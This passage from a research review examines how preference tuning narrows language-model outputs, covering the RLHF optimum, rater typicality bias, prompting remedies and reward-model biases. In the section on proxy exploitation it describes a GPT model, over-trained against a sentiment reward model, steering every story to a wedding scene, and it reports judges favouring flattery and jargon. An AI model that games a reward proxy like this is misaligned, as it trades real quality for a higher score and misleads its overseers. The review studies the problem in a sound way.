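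Whether that is a good trade depends on who is sampling. For someone who reads a handful of outputs, effective diversity is the right measure, and the tuned model is better. A researcher who can discard broken programs automatically might prefer to draw thousands of samples from the base model, because failures waste only computing time and the tuned model may stop producing new programs sooner. The test for validity was also lenient, since a program that returned its input unchanged would pass.

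### Which requests call for variety

Jain and colleagues, who have since retitled their paper *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, ask which differences between answers are worth keeping for each type of request. Besides the types described earlier, they list practical design problems, where the approach should vary, and encyclopedia questions, where answers can offer different factual perspectives. They say advice should vary in viewpoint.

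These distinctions were checked with 22 people. Half judged whether pairs of answers were meaningfully different, with no further guidance, and half applied the definition for the relevant type of request. The two groups' majority verdicts correlated at 0.90 over 105 pairs. The definitions seem to capture what people already mean by "different", although the study was small and left out math problems because the annotators lacked the training to judge them.

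Jain and colleagues then tried to restore variety through prompts. Generic requests for different answers led to errors on questions with a single right answer. Models gave an average of two different answers in five tries, and at least one of those must be wrong. With instructions matched to the type of request, GPT-4o gave one answer to such questions and two or three solution methods for math problems. On stories and advice, the matched instructions produced more distinct answers than the generic ones.

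If the missing variety consisted only of bad answers, restoring it should lower quality. Quality appeared to fall sharply when Jain and colleagues scored it with a reward model and measured diversity by vocabulary. But when they scored quality with a checklist written for each prompt, and measured diversity by the differences that matter for the task, GPT-4o's answers became more varied with almost no loss of quality. The loss was more noticeable for the open models, which also misidentified the type of request about half the time. Language models wrote and applied the checklists, so the result doesn't prove that people would find the varied answers as good. It does suggest that GPT-4o can write good answers that it rarely gives unless asked.

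### Stories

Creative writing is the hardest case for the claim that the loss is only the removal of bad answers, because variety is part of what people want from it and no program can check which stories are correct. The finished Olmo models won more than 97% of story comparisons with the base model but lost 63% of the base model's variety in meaning. The number of distinct stories in a set of 16, as measured by the Vendi score, fell from about 6.9 to about 2.6.

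The judge was GPT-4.1 mini. Karouzos and colleagues corrected for any bias toward the story shown first, and they present the results as "supplementary context". A language model may also favor the same kinds of stories as the models it judges. Even with a perfect judge, the win rate would only show that a typical tuned story beats a typical base story. Suppose one base story in 40 were excellent and unlike anything the tuned model writes. The tuned model could still win more than 97% of comparisons, but about a third of batches of 16 base stories would contain at least one such story.

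The intermediate versions suggest that quality and variety don't trade off at a fixed rate. After SFT, Instruct's stories already won 93% of comparisons with the base model. DPO and reinforcement learning raised that to 97% and removed about a quarter of the remaining variety. A win rate so close to 100% can't measure how much better the later stories were, so they may have improved more than the four-point rise suggests. Nobody compared the finished model's stories directly with those of the SFT version.

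Shypula and colleagues combined quality and variety in one score for stories. For each pair, they multiplied the two stories' quality scores by each other and by how different the stories were. They report in their statistical summary that preference tuning raised this score above the SFT level, but across 12 comparisons of an SFT model with its DPO successor, the score rose in six and fell in six. For the largest Tülu 3 model, prompted without examples, average quality rose from 68% after SFT to 92% at the end of training, while the average difference between stories fell from 57% to 21%. The combined score dropped from 22.8 to 16.0, below the base model's 18.0. GPT-4.1 mini again did the judging, so the two studies don't provide independent evidence about quality.

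Two papers from 2026 suggest that the narrowing of stories goes beyond wording and can be avoided. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that story openings and emotional arcs still became more uniform under training methods designed to preserve diversity, even though those methods had looked successful on measures of wording and embedding distance. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* reports that the narrowing caused by SFT gets worse as models grow. It proposes that developers attach descriptions of meaning to pretraining documents, so that the model learns the full range of those descriptions, and then preserve that range during later training. According to the paper, the resulting model behaves as people prefer without losing the diversity of its pretraining. If that holds up, the usual loss isn't simply a consequence of improving the answers.

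The deflationary claim therefore holds for questions with one right answer, where any other answer is wrong, and for informational questions whose useful answers can all fit in one reply. It also explains most of the loss on HumanEval, where most of the base model's programs failed. In math it explains perhaps a third of the loss, and the rest is lost variety among correct solutions. For stories, jokes and other requests where one output can't contain the alternatives, some of the lost variety was surely bad writing, but no study has shown that most of it was.

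## Would training narrow outputs even if the reward were perfect?

Even if a reward model's scores matched exactly how often people prefer one answer to another, training against it could make a language model almost always give the answer that a modest majority prefers. This follows from the objective that preference fine-tuning maximizes.

### The objective and its best solution

Take a single prompt. Let π(y) be the probability that the model in training gives the answer y, π_ref(y) the probability that the reference model gives it, and r(y) its reward. RLHF searches for the π that maximizes

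J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π_ref(y)].

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence from the reference model. This divergence is zero if the two models match and grows as π moves probability to answers that are rare under π_ref.

With β = 0, the best solution puts all the probability on the answer with the highest reward. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that this holds even if only 51% of raters prefer that answer to its rival. A positive β softens the result. To see by how much, gather both sums into one:

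J(π) = −β Σ π(y) { ln π(y) − ln [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] }.

The quantities π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) need not add up to 1, so they aren't yet probabilities. Dividing each by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective can be written in terms of π* as J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if π equals π*. So π* is the only optimal solution.

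Training that reaches its optimum multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, and a smaller β makes that growth steeper. DPO has the same optimum.

### From a majority to near certainty

The scale of the rewards comes from the Bradley-Terry model, the usual assumption about how raters choose. Under this model, the share of raters who prefer y to a rival answer y′ is

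p = exp(r(y)) / [exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))].

Equal rewards mean an even split, and a gap of 1.39 means an 80/20 split. The odds, p/(1 − p), equal exp(r(y) − r(y′)). Putting this into the formula for π* gives

π*(y) / π*(y′) = [π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′)] × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β).

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, express the same result as a weight for each answer, π_ref(y) · p^(1/β), where p is the share of raters who prefer that answer. They report that developers usually choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exponent 1/β is between 10 and 100.

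If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the optimal policy's odds depend only on the raters' shares and the exponent. An 80/20 split means odds of 4 to 1. Setting β = 0.1 raises those odds to the tenth power, or about a million to 1, so the optimal policy gives the majority's answer about 99.9999% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for closer splits.

| Raters who prefer the answer | Its probability at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
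|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | practically 100% |

The formula also applies to more than two answers. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey about the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage and the other three options get 20%, 15% and 10%. If the reference model gives all four options equal probability and β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the minimum wage more than 99.99% of the probability.

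The model reproduces the raters' shares at β = 1 only because the Bradley-Terry model fixes the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so rescaling the rewards changes the exponent even if β stays the same.

If exactly half of the raters prefer each answer, however, the odds are 1 to 1, and 1 to any power is still 1, so the optimum keeps the reference model's proportions. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the optimum would settle on one of two synonyms nearly every time even when raters have no strong preference between them. Their formula supports this only if raters lean at least slightly toward one synonym, though at β = 0.01 a lean of 51 to 49 is enough.

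### Is the KL penalty to blame?

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty, although the optimum would be even narrower without it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that the pressure to collapse comes from maximizing average reward, and that the penalty only opposes it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that every answer the reference model can give keeps a probability above zero. The proof is correct, but it is compatible with the arithmetic above, because a probability of one in a million is above zero and no user will notice the difference.

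A fairer complaint is that no single value of β can balance every pair of answers. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues give an example in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025; published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026). One answer has a reward of 0.75 and a reference probability of about 1.7%, and another has a reward of 1 and a reference probability of about 0.26%. The formula makes them equally likely only at β ≈ 0.13. Above that value, the answer with the higher reference probability is more likely, and below it, the answer with the higher reward is. A different pair would need a different β.

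Developers also can't simply choose a high β, because the model then stays varied mostly by learning little from the raters. When Xiao and colleagues trained Llama 2 with ordinary RLHF at β = 1, the model's KL divergence from its starting point was only 0.01, compared with 0.05 at β = 0.1.

At the other extreme, GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as common. At that strength, a reward gap of 0.1 between two equally familiar answers makes the better one more than 10^43 times as likely. They conclude that solving the problem correctly produces collapse, and that better data or more computing power wouldn't prevent it.

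Other researchers have blamed the kind of KL divergence instead. RLHF uses the "reverse" form, which has a reputation for seeking one mode. The reputation comes from cases where a simple curve approximates a distribution with two peaks. Minimizing the reverse divergence fits the curve to one peak, while minimizing the "forward" divergence stretches it over both. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) build on this idea and argue that researchers have neglected alternative divergences in training on checkable answers. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) accepts the same reasoning but modifies DPO to seek modes more strongly, on the grounds that this often improves performance.

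GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the two-peak picture applies to models too inflexible to represent both peaks. A language model can represent them, so the outcome depends on whether the optimum itself has one peak or several. A forward penalty changes the formula for the optimum, but at low β that optimum can also concentrate on a single answer. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that real models may be unable to reach the ideal distribution exactly, in which case a small β favors whichever reachable model gives valid answers more often, even if it gives only a few different ones.

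### Habits the model inherits

The optimum depends on the reference model as well as on the raters, so even with an exactly correct reward, it can strongly favor the option that only a minority prefers. Suppose people prefer a suggestion of tea to one of coffee by 60 to 40, and the reference model suggests coffee 90% of the time. Even at β = 1, the weights are 0.1 × 0.6 for tea and 0.9 × 0.4 for coffee, so the optimum suggests coffee 86% of the time.

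Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case "preference collapse", in which the reference model's bias is so strong that the raters' preferences have almost no effect. They prove that replacing the KL divergence with another member of the broad family of f-divergences doesn't remove this inherited bias. Stopping training early reduces it but can't eliminate it, because the target itself is biased.

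To see how often this might happen, they drew two answers to each prompt from Llama 2 and compared their probabilities. The reference model very often made one answer overwhelmingly more likely than the other, whereas the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect this is due to length, because a text's probability is the product of its words' probabilities and so shrinks as the text gets longer. If so, the measurement is weak evidence of which opinions the model favors. A long answer in favor of tea may be far less likely than a short one in favor of coffee, but the many possible long answers in favor of tea could together make up most of what the model writes.

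Inheritance matters most when a program checks the answers and gives every correct one the same reward. The reward terms then cancel, and any two correct answers keep the probability ratio they had in the reference model, whatever β is. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a second cause of collapse, because a correct answer that was rare stays rare relative to a common one. But the optimum doesn't make the correct answers less varied than they were in the reference model. The Olmo models' correct solutions to math problems did lose a good deal of variety, so the loss must come from other stages of training, or from training that doesn't end at the optimum. The last stage for Olmo's reasoning version also had no KL penalty. Without one, every mix of correct answers earns the same reward, so the objective doesn't determine the final mix.

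An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that real training can produce narrower outputs than the optimum. They asked a small Qwen model for a random number, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. All but one of the ordinary training runs ended with a model that gave only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model already favored, but sometimes 2. According to the formula, every run should have kept the starting ratio. Chance is a likely reason for the difference, since each update uses a small batch of samples, and a number that happens to come up more often gets more reinforcement. The conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* says that the objective induces collapse regardless of the algorithm. This task is weak support for that claim, because the objective's optimum here includes both numbers.

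Their remedy raises the reward of good but rare answers just enough to make all good answers equally likely at the optimum. In the number task, many runs then gave 1 and 2 almost equally often. On open-ended questions, the average number of distinct answers in ten rose from 3.9 with a standard method to 4.1 and 4.6 with two versions of the remedy. A separate reward model also scored the answers higher, but the average embedding distance between answers barely changed.

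Training can also stop before it has narrowed the outputs as much as the formula predicts. With an exponent of 10 or more and rewards that differ from story to story, the formula predicts less variety than the finished Olmo models' stories had. So the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

### A repair that separates the two jobs

The KL divergence is the difference between two quantities. The cross-entropy, H(π, π_ref) = −Σ π(y) ln π_ref(y), is low when the model keeps to answers that are common under the reference. The entropy, H(π) = −Σ π(y) ln π(y), is high when the model spreads its probability widely. In ordinary RLHF, β controls the weight of both. Slocum and colleagues propose Soft Preference Learning (SPL), which gives the entropy a weight of its own, α, and maximizes

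Σ π(y) r(y) + α H(π) − β H(π, π_ref).

The same derivation as before gives each answer the weight π_ref(y)^(β/α) · p^(1/α). Setting α = β gives ordinary RLHF. With α = 1 and a reference model that favors no answer, the trained model matches the raters' shares at any β. Setting α = 1 also weakens the reference model's own lean. At β = 0.1, for example, a 90/10 lean shrinks to about 55/45.

If the shared weight removes variety, raising α alone should restore it. SPL flattens the probabilities of whole answers, whereas a higher sampling temperature acts on one word at a time. In theory, SPL preserves the answers' ranking, so the best answer remains the most likely.

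Slocum and colleagues first tested SPL on conversation. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset of human preferences, with β fixed at 0.1 and α between 0.1 and 1.1. SPL offered a better trade-off between variety and quality than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine pairings of three variety measures with three quality measures. In six of them, it also beat methods that raise the temperature but cut off unlikely words. When asked twice for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close relative, the DPO model wrote both times about a Dr. Amelia and her sick father. With α = 0.2, the SPL model wrote about Dr. Alanna and her mother, then about Dr. Emma Hughes and her sister.

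The second of those stories also shows the drawback. It says that someone named Brenden "flickered in her thoughts" but never explains who Brenden is. Quality fell as α rose, although the text wasn't mostly nonsense even at the highest setting. SPL worked best somewhere between ordinary DPO and the setting that reproduces the raters' shares.

The losses were clearer in mathematics, where the researchers sampled 128 solutions to each problem and counted the problem as solved if any was correct. The table gives their results for GSM8K.

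| GSM8K problems solved | DPO | DPO, temperature 1.1 | SPL, α = 0.11 | SPL, α = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, one try | 34% | 26% | 24% | 22% |
| Medium, 128 tries | 85% | 80% | 81% | 74% |
| Hard, 128 tries | 49% | 54% | 58% | 43% |

On hard problems, a small increase in variety helped when the model had many tries, but a slightly larger one hurt. Ordinary DPO usually did better on easy and medium problems. On the hard problems in MATH, a more difficult set, SPL at α = 0.12 solved 32% in 128 tries, compared with 28% for DPO. When both methods also discarded unlikely words, SPL still did best on the hard MATH problems, but DPO did best on the hard GSM8K problems.

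The drop on easy problems is surprisingly large, given that raising α from 0.10 to 0.11 lowers the exponent only from 10 to about 9, which would still give an 80/20 majority more than 99.999% of the probability. But that calculation assumes two possible answers. A written solution can go wrong in a vast number of ways, and small gains in the probability of each can add up to a considerable total.

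Xiao and colleagues ran into an extreme form of this problem. Their first fix dropped the reference model and kept only the entropy term, which in theory reproduces the raters' preferences exactly. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way wrote unnatural text, with a perplexity of 2,344, compared with 7 under ordinary RLHF. A perplexity of 7 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely words. Most possible strings of words are meaningless, and a reward model trained on real answers can't score them reliably.

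Their second version applied the entropy term only to answers to which the reference model gave a reasonably high probability. The text became readable again, and the gap between the model's preferences and the reward model's shrank by 29% for Llama 2 and 41% for the smaller model. The text did not clearly become more varied. At the setting that gave the 29% reduction, Llama 2's answers were more than twice as long as under ordinary RLHF, and their measured entropy was lower (0.79 instead of 1.05).

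These repairs are only partly convincing as a test of cause, because rewarding entropy should increase variety no matter what removed it. Slocum and colleagues' multiple-choice results fit their explanation more closely. Each answer is a single letter, so meaningless text isn't an issue. The formula predicts overconfidence, and DPO did make the model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy. Raising α shrank this error until the model was better calibrated than the starting model, with about the same accuracy. A more direct test would train models on preferences with a known split, such as 60/40, and check whether their outputs follow p^(1/β) as β changes.

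### Maximizing a preference and representing it

The formula produces narrowing without any error in the reward, so the simplest version of proxy exploitation can't be the whole story.

Whether this narrowing is a fault depends on what the model is used for. Suppose four people in five prefer one coffee joke, the fifth prefers another, and each person asks for a single joke. A model that always tells the majority's favorite pleases 80% of them. A model that picks a joke at random for each person, in proportion to these preferences, pleases 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Always telling the favorite satisfies more people, which supports the view that training faithfully reflects what people asked for. Matching the proportions represents the group more accurately, which matters more if someone wants to know what people think about income inequality. Xiao and colleagues ask for matching only on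 prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on opinion or taste. Neither calculation covers a person who wants ten different jokes, or determines how the model should serve people with the minority preference.

An 80/20 split can also arise in several ways. Perhaps 80% of people always prefer the first joke, in which case the model could find out who is asking. Perhaps everyone prefers the first joke four times out of five and would enjoy the other one now and then. Or perhaps the first joke is better, and raters misjudge it one time in five. The Bradley-Terry model assigns the same rewards in all three cases, so even a reward that is perfect in this sense reflects only how the votes divided.

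Sharpening is useful if the disagreement between raters is mostly error. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagree 37% of the time in HH-RLHF and say that much of this is probably random noise. (Xiao and colleagues also cite a figure of 37%, but attribute it to OpenAI's raters.) If one answer in each pair really is better and all the disagreement comes from independent mistakes, each rater would choose the worse answer about 24% of the time. With an even reference, a model at β = 1 would reproduce that error rate, while at β = 0.1 it would give the worse answer about once in 77,000 answers. In this case the exponent works like a majority vote, and Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise of this kind may be one reason why quality fell at high α.

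A majority vote corrects raters' random mistakes but not the mistakes they share. If raters would split evenly between two jokes on their merits, but a preference for familiar jokes shifts the split to 55/45, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 produces the familiar joke 88% of the time.

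## Does the reward favour familiar text for the wrong reasons?

Zhang and colleagues argue that all human preference data contains a bias toward familiar text, and that this bias is a basic cause of mode collapse. If they are right, training exploits a flaw in raters' judgment, and the loss of output diversity is a case of proxy exploitation.

### How a slight lean becomes a habit

They write the reward for an answer y as

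r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_base(y).

Here r_true(y) is the answer's actual usefulness, π_base(y) is the probability the base model assigns to it, and α is the strength of the raters' typicality bias. Because a base model has learned from an enormous amount of text, the text to which it assigns high probability is roughly the text that people find familiar. If α is positive, the more familiar of two equally useful answers therefore gets the higher reward.

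With this reward, the best solution of the RLHF objective is

π*(y) ∝ π_base(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The second factor is the same for equally useful answers, so among them training only raises the base model's probabilities to the power γ.

Suppose a base model tells the mugging joke 60% of the time and the latte joke 40% of the time, and the two are equally good. An unbiased reward would leave those shares unchanged. With α = 0.5, the mugging joke's reward is higher by 0.5 × ln(60/40), or about 0.2, so 55% of raters pick it. With β = 0.1, γ is 6, and the new shares are proportional to 0.6⁶ and 0.4⁶, or about 92% and 8%. Having more jokes doesn't help much. If the base model tells one joke 30% of the time, another 20% and five others 10% each, the first joke's share rises to 91%.

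Zhang and colleagues use the base model both to measure familiarity and as the reference for the KL penalty. Developers usually use the SFT model as the reference instead. In that case γ no longer applies exactly, but the bias is still in the same direction.

In this account, the reward model can match raters' choices perfectly and still be biased. Collecting more preferences wouldn't help because, as Skobelev and colleagues point out, a bias that the whole population of raters shares persists however large the dataset is.

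### Do raters lean toward the familiar?

Zhang and colleagues tested this with HelpSteer, a dataset in which each answer has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings, and calculated how likely each answer was under two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. Raters tended to find the likelier answer more helpful, which shouldn't happen if only correctness mattered to them. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, each with a margin of about 0.07. When an answer went from one standard deviation less likely than the other to one standard deviation more likely, its predicted chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points. A second version of the test, which used 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness statistically instead of matching on it, gave estimates of 0.46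 and 0.49.

But one of two equally correct answers can still be better because it is clearer, better organized or more complete. Clear prose is probably also easier for a base model to predict than clumsy prose, so raters who rewarded only clarity could still produce a positive α. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) provides some evidence for this. Its raters compared scientific passages with versions that a language model had polished and tended to prefer the polished ones, with clarity among the strongest reasons. This evidence is indirect because polished text isn't necessarily text to which a base model assigns high probability.

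Matching on correctness could also hide some of the bias. People tend to judge easy-to-read text as more truthful. If the raters did this, they scored those answers too high on correctness, and matching on the scores removed part of the effect it was meant to isolate.

One way to test this is to compare texts of equal quality that differ only in how predictable they are. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tried to make such pairs of stories with Zephyr and failed. They measured predictability by how probable each word was, on average, under another model. Raising the temperature made the stories less predictable, but one of them contradicted itself about whether a river existed. When they instead picked the less predictable stories from an ordinary batch, they also found broken plots, including a clock that was a neon readout in one sentence and a metal ball in the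 next. Reading blind, the two researchers preferred the more predictable story in six of eight pairs. Eight pairs from one small model are weak evidence, and human writers can be surprising and coherent at once. Still, raters who choose the familiar story may often do so because it makes more sense.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether base models agree with raters before any preference training. Across five base models and four preference datasets, the base model gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs. The check did not control for quality, and a model trained on a lot of competent writing would probably give competent writing the higher probability more often than not. The preferences in one of the four datasets came from GPT-4, so that part of the result is not evidence about human psychology.

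### A problem with the units

The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, summed over its tokens (words or pieces of words), while the test uses the average per token. The estimate of 0.57 therefore can't be used directly in γ = 1 + α/β.

For a joke of 20 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.57/20, or about 0.03, on the total. With β = 0.1, γ is then about 1.3, not 6.7. Training would move the two jokes from 60/40 to about 63/37, instead of 94/6. For longer answers, γ is even closer to 1.

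Zhang and colleagues had a good reason to average instead of using the total. Every extra word lowers a text's probability, so a weight of 0.57 on the total would mean that raters almost always choose the shorter answer, but they don't.

The bias could still have a large effect when answers differ widely in familiarity. In the matched pairs, being one standard deviation more familiar multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 1.42 or 1.47, depending on the base model. At β = 0.1, the optimum raises that factor to the tenth power, giving 33 or 47. The data therefore support a bias, large enough for training to amplify, toward familiar text or something correlated with it, but not the claim that two almost equally familiar jokes end up at 92 to 8.

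### What a different prompt brings back

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that requires no retraining. Their method, verbalized sampling, is a prompt that asks for several answers at once, each with a probability, like the request for five coffee jokes that produced the one about a latte in therapy. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt. For "tell me a joke", that is one particular joke, but for a request for a set of jokes with probabilities, it is a varied set.

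They tried this on poems, stories and jokes, with models from several companies. The table compares it with a plain request and a request for a simple list. The percentages are average embedding distances. The ratings come from 30 people per task, who scored pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | Plain request | List | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, distance | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
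| Stories, distance | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| Jokes, distance | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Verbalized sampling made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a plain request did, according to the abstract of the version Zhang and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Much of this gain comes from asking for several answers together, since a simple list achieved 59% of it for stories and 89% for jokes. A model writing its third joke has the first two in its context, so it can avoid repeating them however training affected the jokes it writes singly. Asking for probabilities as well does seem to add something, most visibly for stories, where people saw almost no difference between the list and the plain request.

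A language model, not a human, scored the quality of these outputs. The basic prompt lowered the scores somewhat, mainly for smaller models. Two other versions, one in which the model reasoned first and one in which it answered over several turns, raised the scores of larger models.

The most informative result comes from the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, whose diversity with a plain request fell from 22.5% in the base model to 5.3% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at about 15%, or two thirds of the base model's level. Evidently the model could still produce most of the variety, but no longer did so in response to a plain request.

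Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found the same thing with a different method. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, with one answer per request, and it answered A all 200 times. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it correctly gave 70/30. Describing the distribution was a weak test, since the researchers had set the numbers themselves, but they also used real opinion surveys. They had GPT-4o play 100 people of different backgrounds, one at a time, and pooled the answers. The result was 0.46 away from the real survey, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. When they asked for the whole distribution of public opinion in a single request, the error fell to 0.22.

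These results support the idea that training hides variety without deleting it, but they make it less clear that raters are the cause. Jang and colleagues found that OLMo-2 got worse at varying its single answers at every stage of training, including SFT. A Mistral model whose published training recipe has no RLHF also got much worse, with its average error on five simple targets rising from 0.20 to 0.45. Verbalized sampling should work against any cause that changes a model's single answers but not its knowledge, so its success isn't evidence for typicality bias in particular.

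Asking for improbable text doesn't work reliably on every model either. Nik Khah and Bahreini told Zephyr to write a story that it would give a probability below 10%. It wrote about apocalypses and hidden rooms, and the stories were, if anything, slightly more predictable than usual. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that bigger models benefit more.

Researchers disagree about how much to rely on fixes of this kind. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably increased the measured diversity of answers, and they stress that it takes few resources and is open to anyone, while only developers can retrain a model. In the October 2026 version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues accept that such methods are part of the solution but object that relying on them alone leaves users to find and choose the right one. For example, a user who has only ever seen the mugging joke may not know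 to ask for a different one.

### Preferences that no rater had

In the cases so far, the raters themselves chose the familiar answer. A reward model can also learn preferences that nobody had, and then it is much simpler to argue that the model trained on it is exploiting the reward.

Researchers at OpenAI once accidentally let a GPT model train too far against a reward model that scored how positive a text sounded. Whatever the prompt, the model's text ended up at a wedding party. Usually the story got there by a plausible route, but at least once the model cut the story off with a section break and started an unrelated one about a wedding. This probably happened because the reward model was a crude measure of sentiment and rated weddings as positive with more confidence than any other happy event.

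Nobody wanted this result. The score was a proxy for positive writing, and training raised it in the easiest way, which made the stories worse. A reader could often spot the fault in one or two outputs, without measuring diversity. The coffee joke differs in these respects, because each telling is a decent answer to the request and raters may well have preferred it.

Modern reward models make similar but less absurd mistakes. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for them by changing one feature of an answer at a time. A language model rewrote each answer to make it longer, vaguer, more flattering, heavier in jargon or more like a list. It then rewrote the result to remove that feature, so that both versions in a pair had been rewritten. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs, with three votes per pair. Four reward models, all trained on the same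 public collection of preferences, scored the same pairs.

The reward models disagreed with the human majority on about 39% of pairs, where chance would give about 50%. For jargon and vagueness, they did worse than chance. On average across the five features, answers with more of a feature got slightly less approval from people (a correlation of −0.12) and noticeably more from the reward model (+0.36). Language models acting as judges picked the flattering answer 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

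The reward models strongly preferred both lists and jargon, but only the preference for jargon was an error. In a sample of their training data, raters had picked the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had one. The reward models preferred lists in 89.5% of the test pairs, and people in the test preferred them about as often. Raters had also leaned toward jargon in the training data, but only by 54.4% to 45.6%. The reward models turned that slight lean into a strong preference, which the people in the test didn't share.

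Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, and they did no worse on a standard test of reward models. For lists, however, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the extra training penalized something people liked. Developers therefore need to know whether a preference is a bias before they try to remove it.

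None of this evidence measures narrowing directly. A model that learns to be vague and use bullet points will probably write answers that look alike, but Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't test that. Some of the errors also favor unfamiliar wording, such as "adipocyte lipolysis" for losing fat.

Jiang and colleagues address variety more directly, because they studied open-ended requests with many good answers. They found that the scores of reward models and language-model judges tracked the average human rating less well on answers that raters disagreed about, and also among answers of similar quality. They worry that reward models give clearly different scores to answers that people like equally, and that training then inflates the difference. This is plausible, but the lower correlation among answers of similar quality is weak evidence for it. When answers have similar human ratings, most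 of the remaining differences in rating are due to chance, so even an excellent reward model would predict them poorly. A better measure would be how much a reward model's scores differ between answers that people rate the same.

### Training changes the writing more than the taste

If preference training teaches a model to value familiar text, the model should also prefer familiar text when it judges other models' writing. In their main experiment, from September 2026, Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this on two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Every version, from the base model onward, wrote stories for ten prompts and then compared 200 pairs of stories from the other family. Base models can't reliably follow an instruction to give a verdict, so the researchers measured the probability that each model gave to "A" or "B" as the next word, and averaged the results over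 both orders of the stories.

Training made the models' stories more predictable, as expected. Surprise per token, measured with a base model from the other family, was 7% to 9% lower for stories by the trained versions of OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% lower for those by the trained versions of Zephyr. Training barely changed how the models judged stories. When they were asked which of two stories was better, no trained version's estimated preference for the more predictable one was even one percentage point higher than its base model's. These estimates are very uncertain because there were only ten prompts, and the data are compatible with an increase of about five points on the pairs that differed most in predictability.

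Training did give the judges other biases, such as a growing preference for whichever story appeared in a particular position. Both base models could distinguish a story from the same words in random order when asked which was more creative, but none of the trained versions passed that check. Zephyr's SFT version chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. For a developer using such a model to reward creativity, this would be a more urgent problem than a preference for clichés.

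This evidence doesn't refute typicality bias, because it concerns how a tuned model judges text. Human raters or a separate reward model could still have favoured familiar text during training, and a model can learn to write such text without learning to rate it higher.

Another result from the same experiment is harder to reconcile with the theory. Nearly all of the fall in surprise, measured with the outside base model, happened during SFT, before any training on preference pairs. DPO then made the stories slightly more surprising, shrinking the reduction from 24.9% to 24.0% for Zephyr and from 9.2% to 7.0% for OLMo-2. If the preference data rewarded text for being likely under a base model, DPO should have made the stories less surprising. Liu found that DPO made Zephyr's next-word predictions much more concentrated, so it may have narrowed the model toward something other than typical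 text.

This test is open to objections. Liu used factual questions instead of stories, and an average over words could miss a familiar plot told in less familiar language. The DPO stories also scored as more familiar than the SFT ones under each family's own finished model, although for Zephyr that model had generated the DPO stories. Even so, the test is the closest thing to a direct check of the formula's prediction about finished text, and the prediction didn't hold.

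The example answers used in SFT are a more obvious possible cause of the diversity lost at that stage than biased raters. Many models often write about a man named Elias and a lighthouse. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced this habit, in one open model, to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. A model trained on thousands of lighthouse stories can pick up the habit without any rater bias. Biased raters might have influenced the model that wrote those stories, but that is speculation.

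### Is liking the familiar a mistake?

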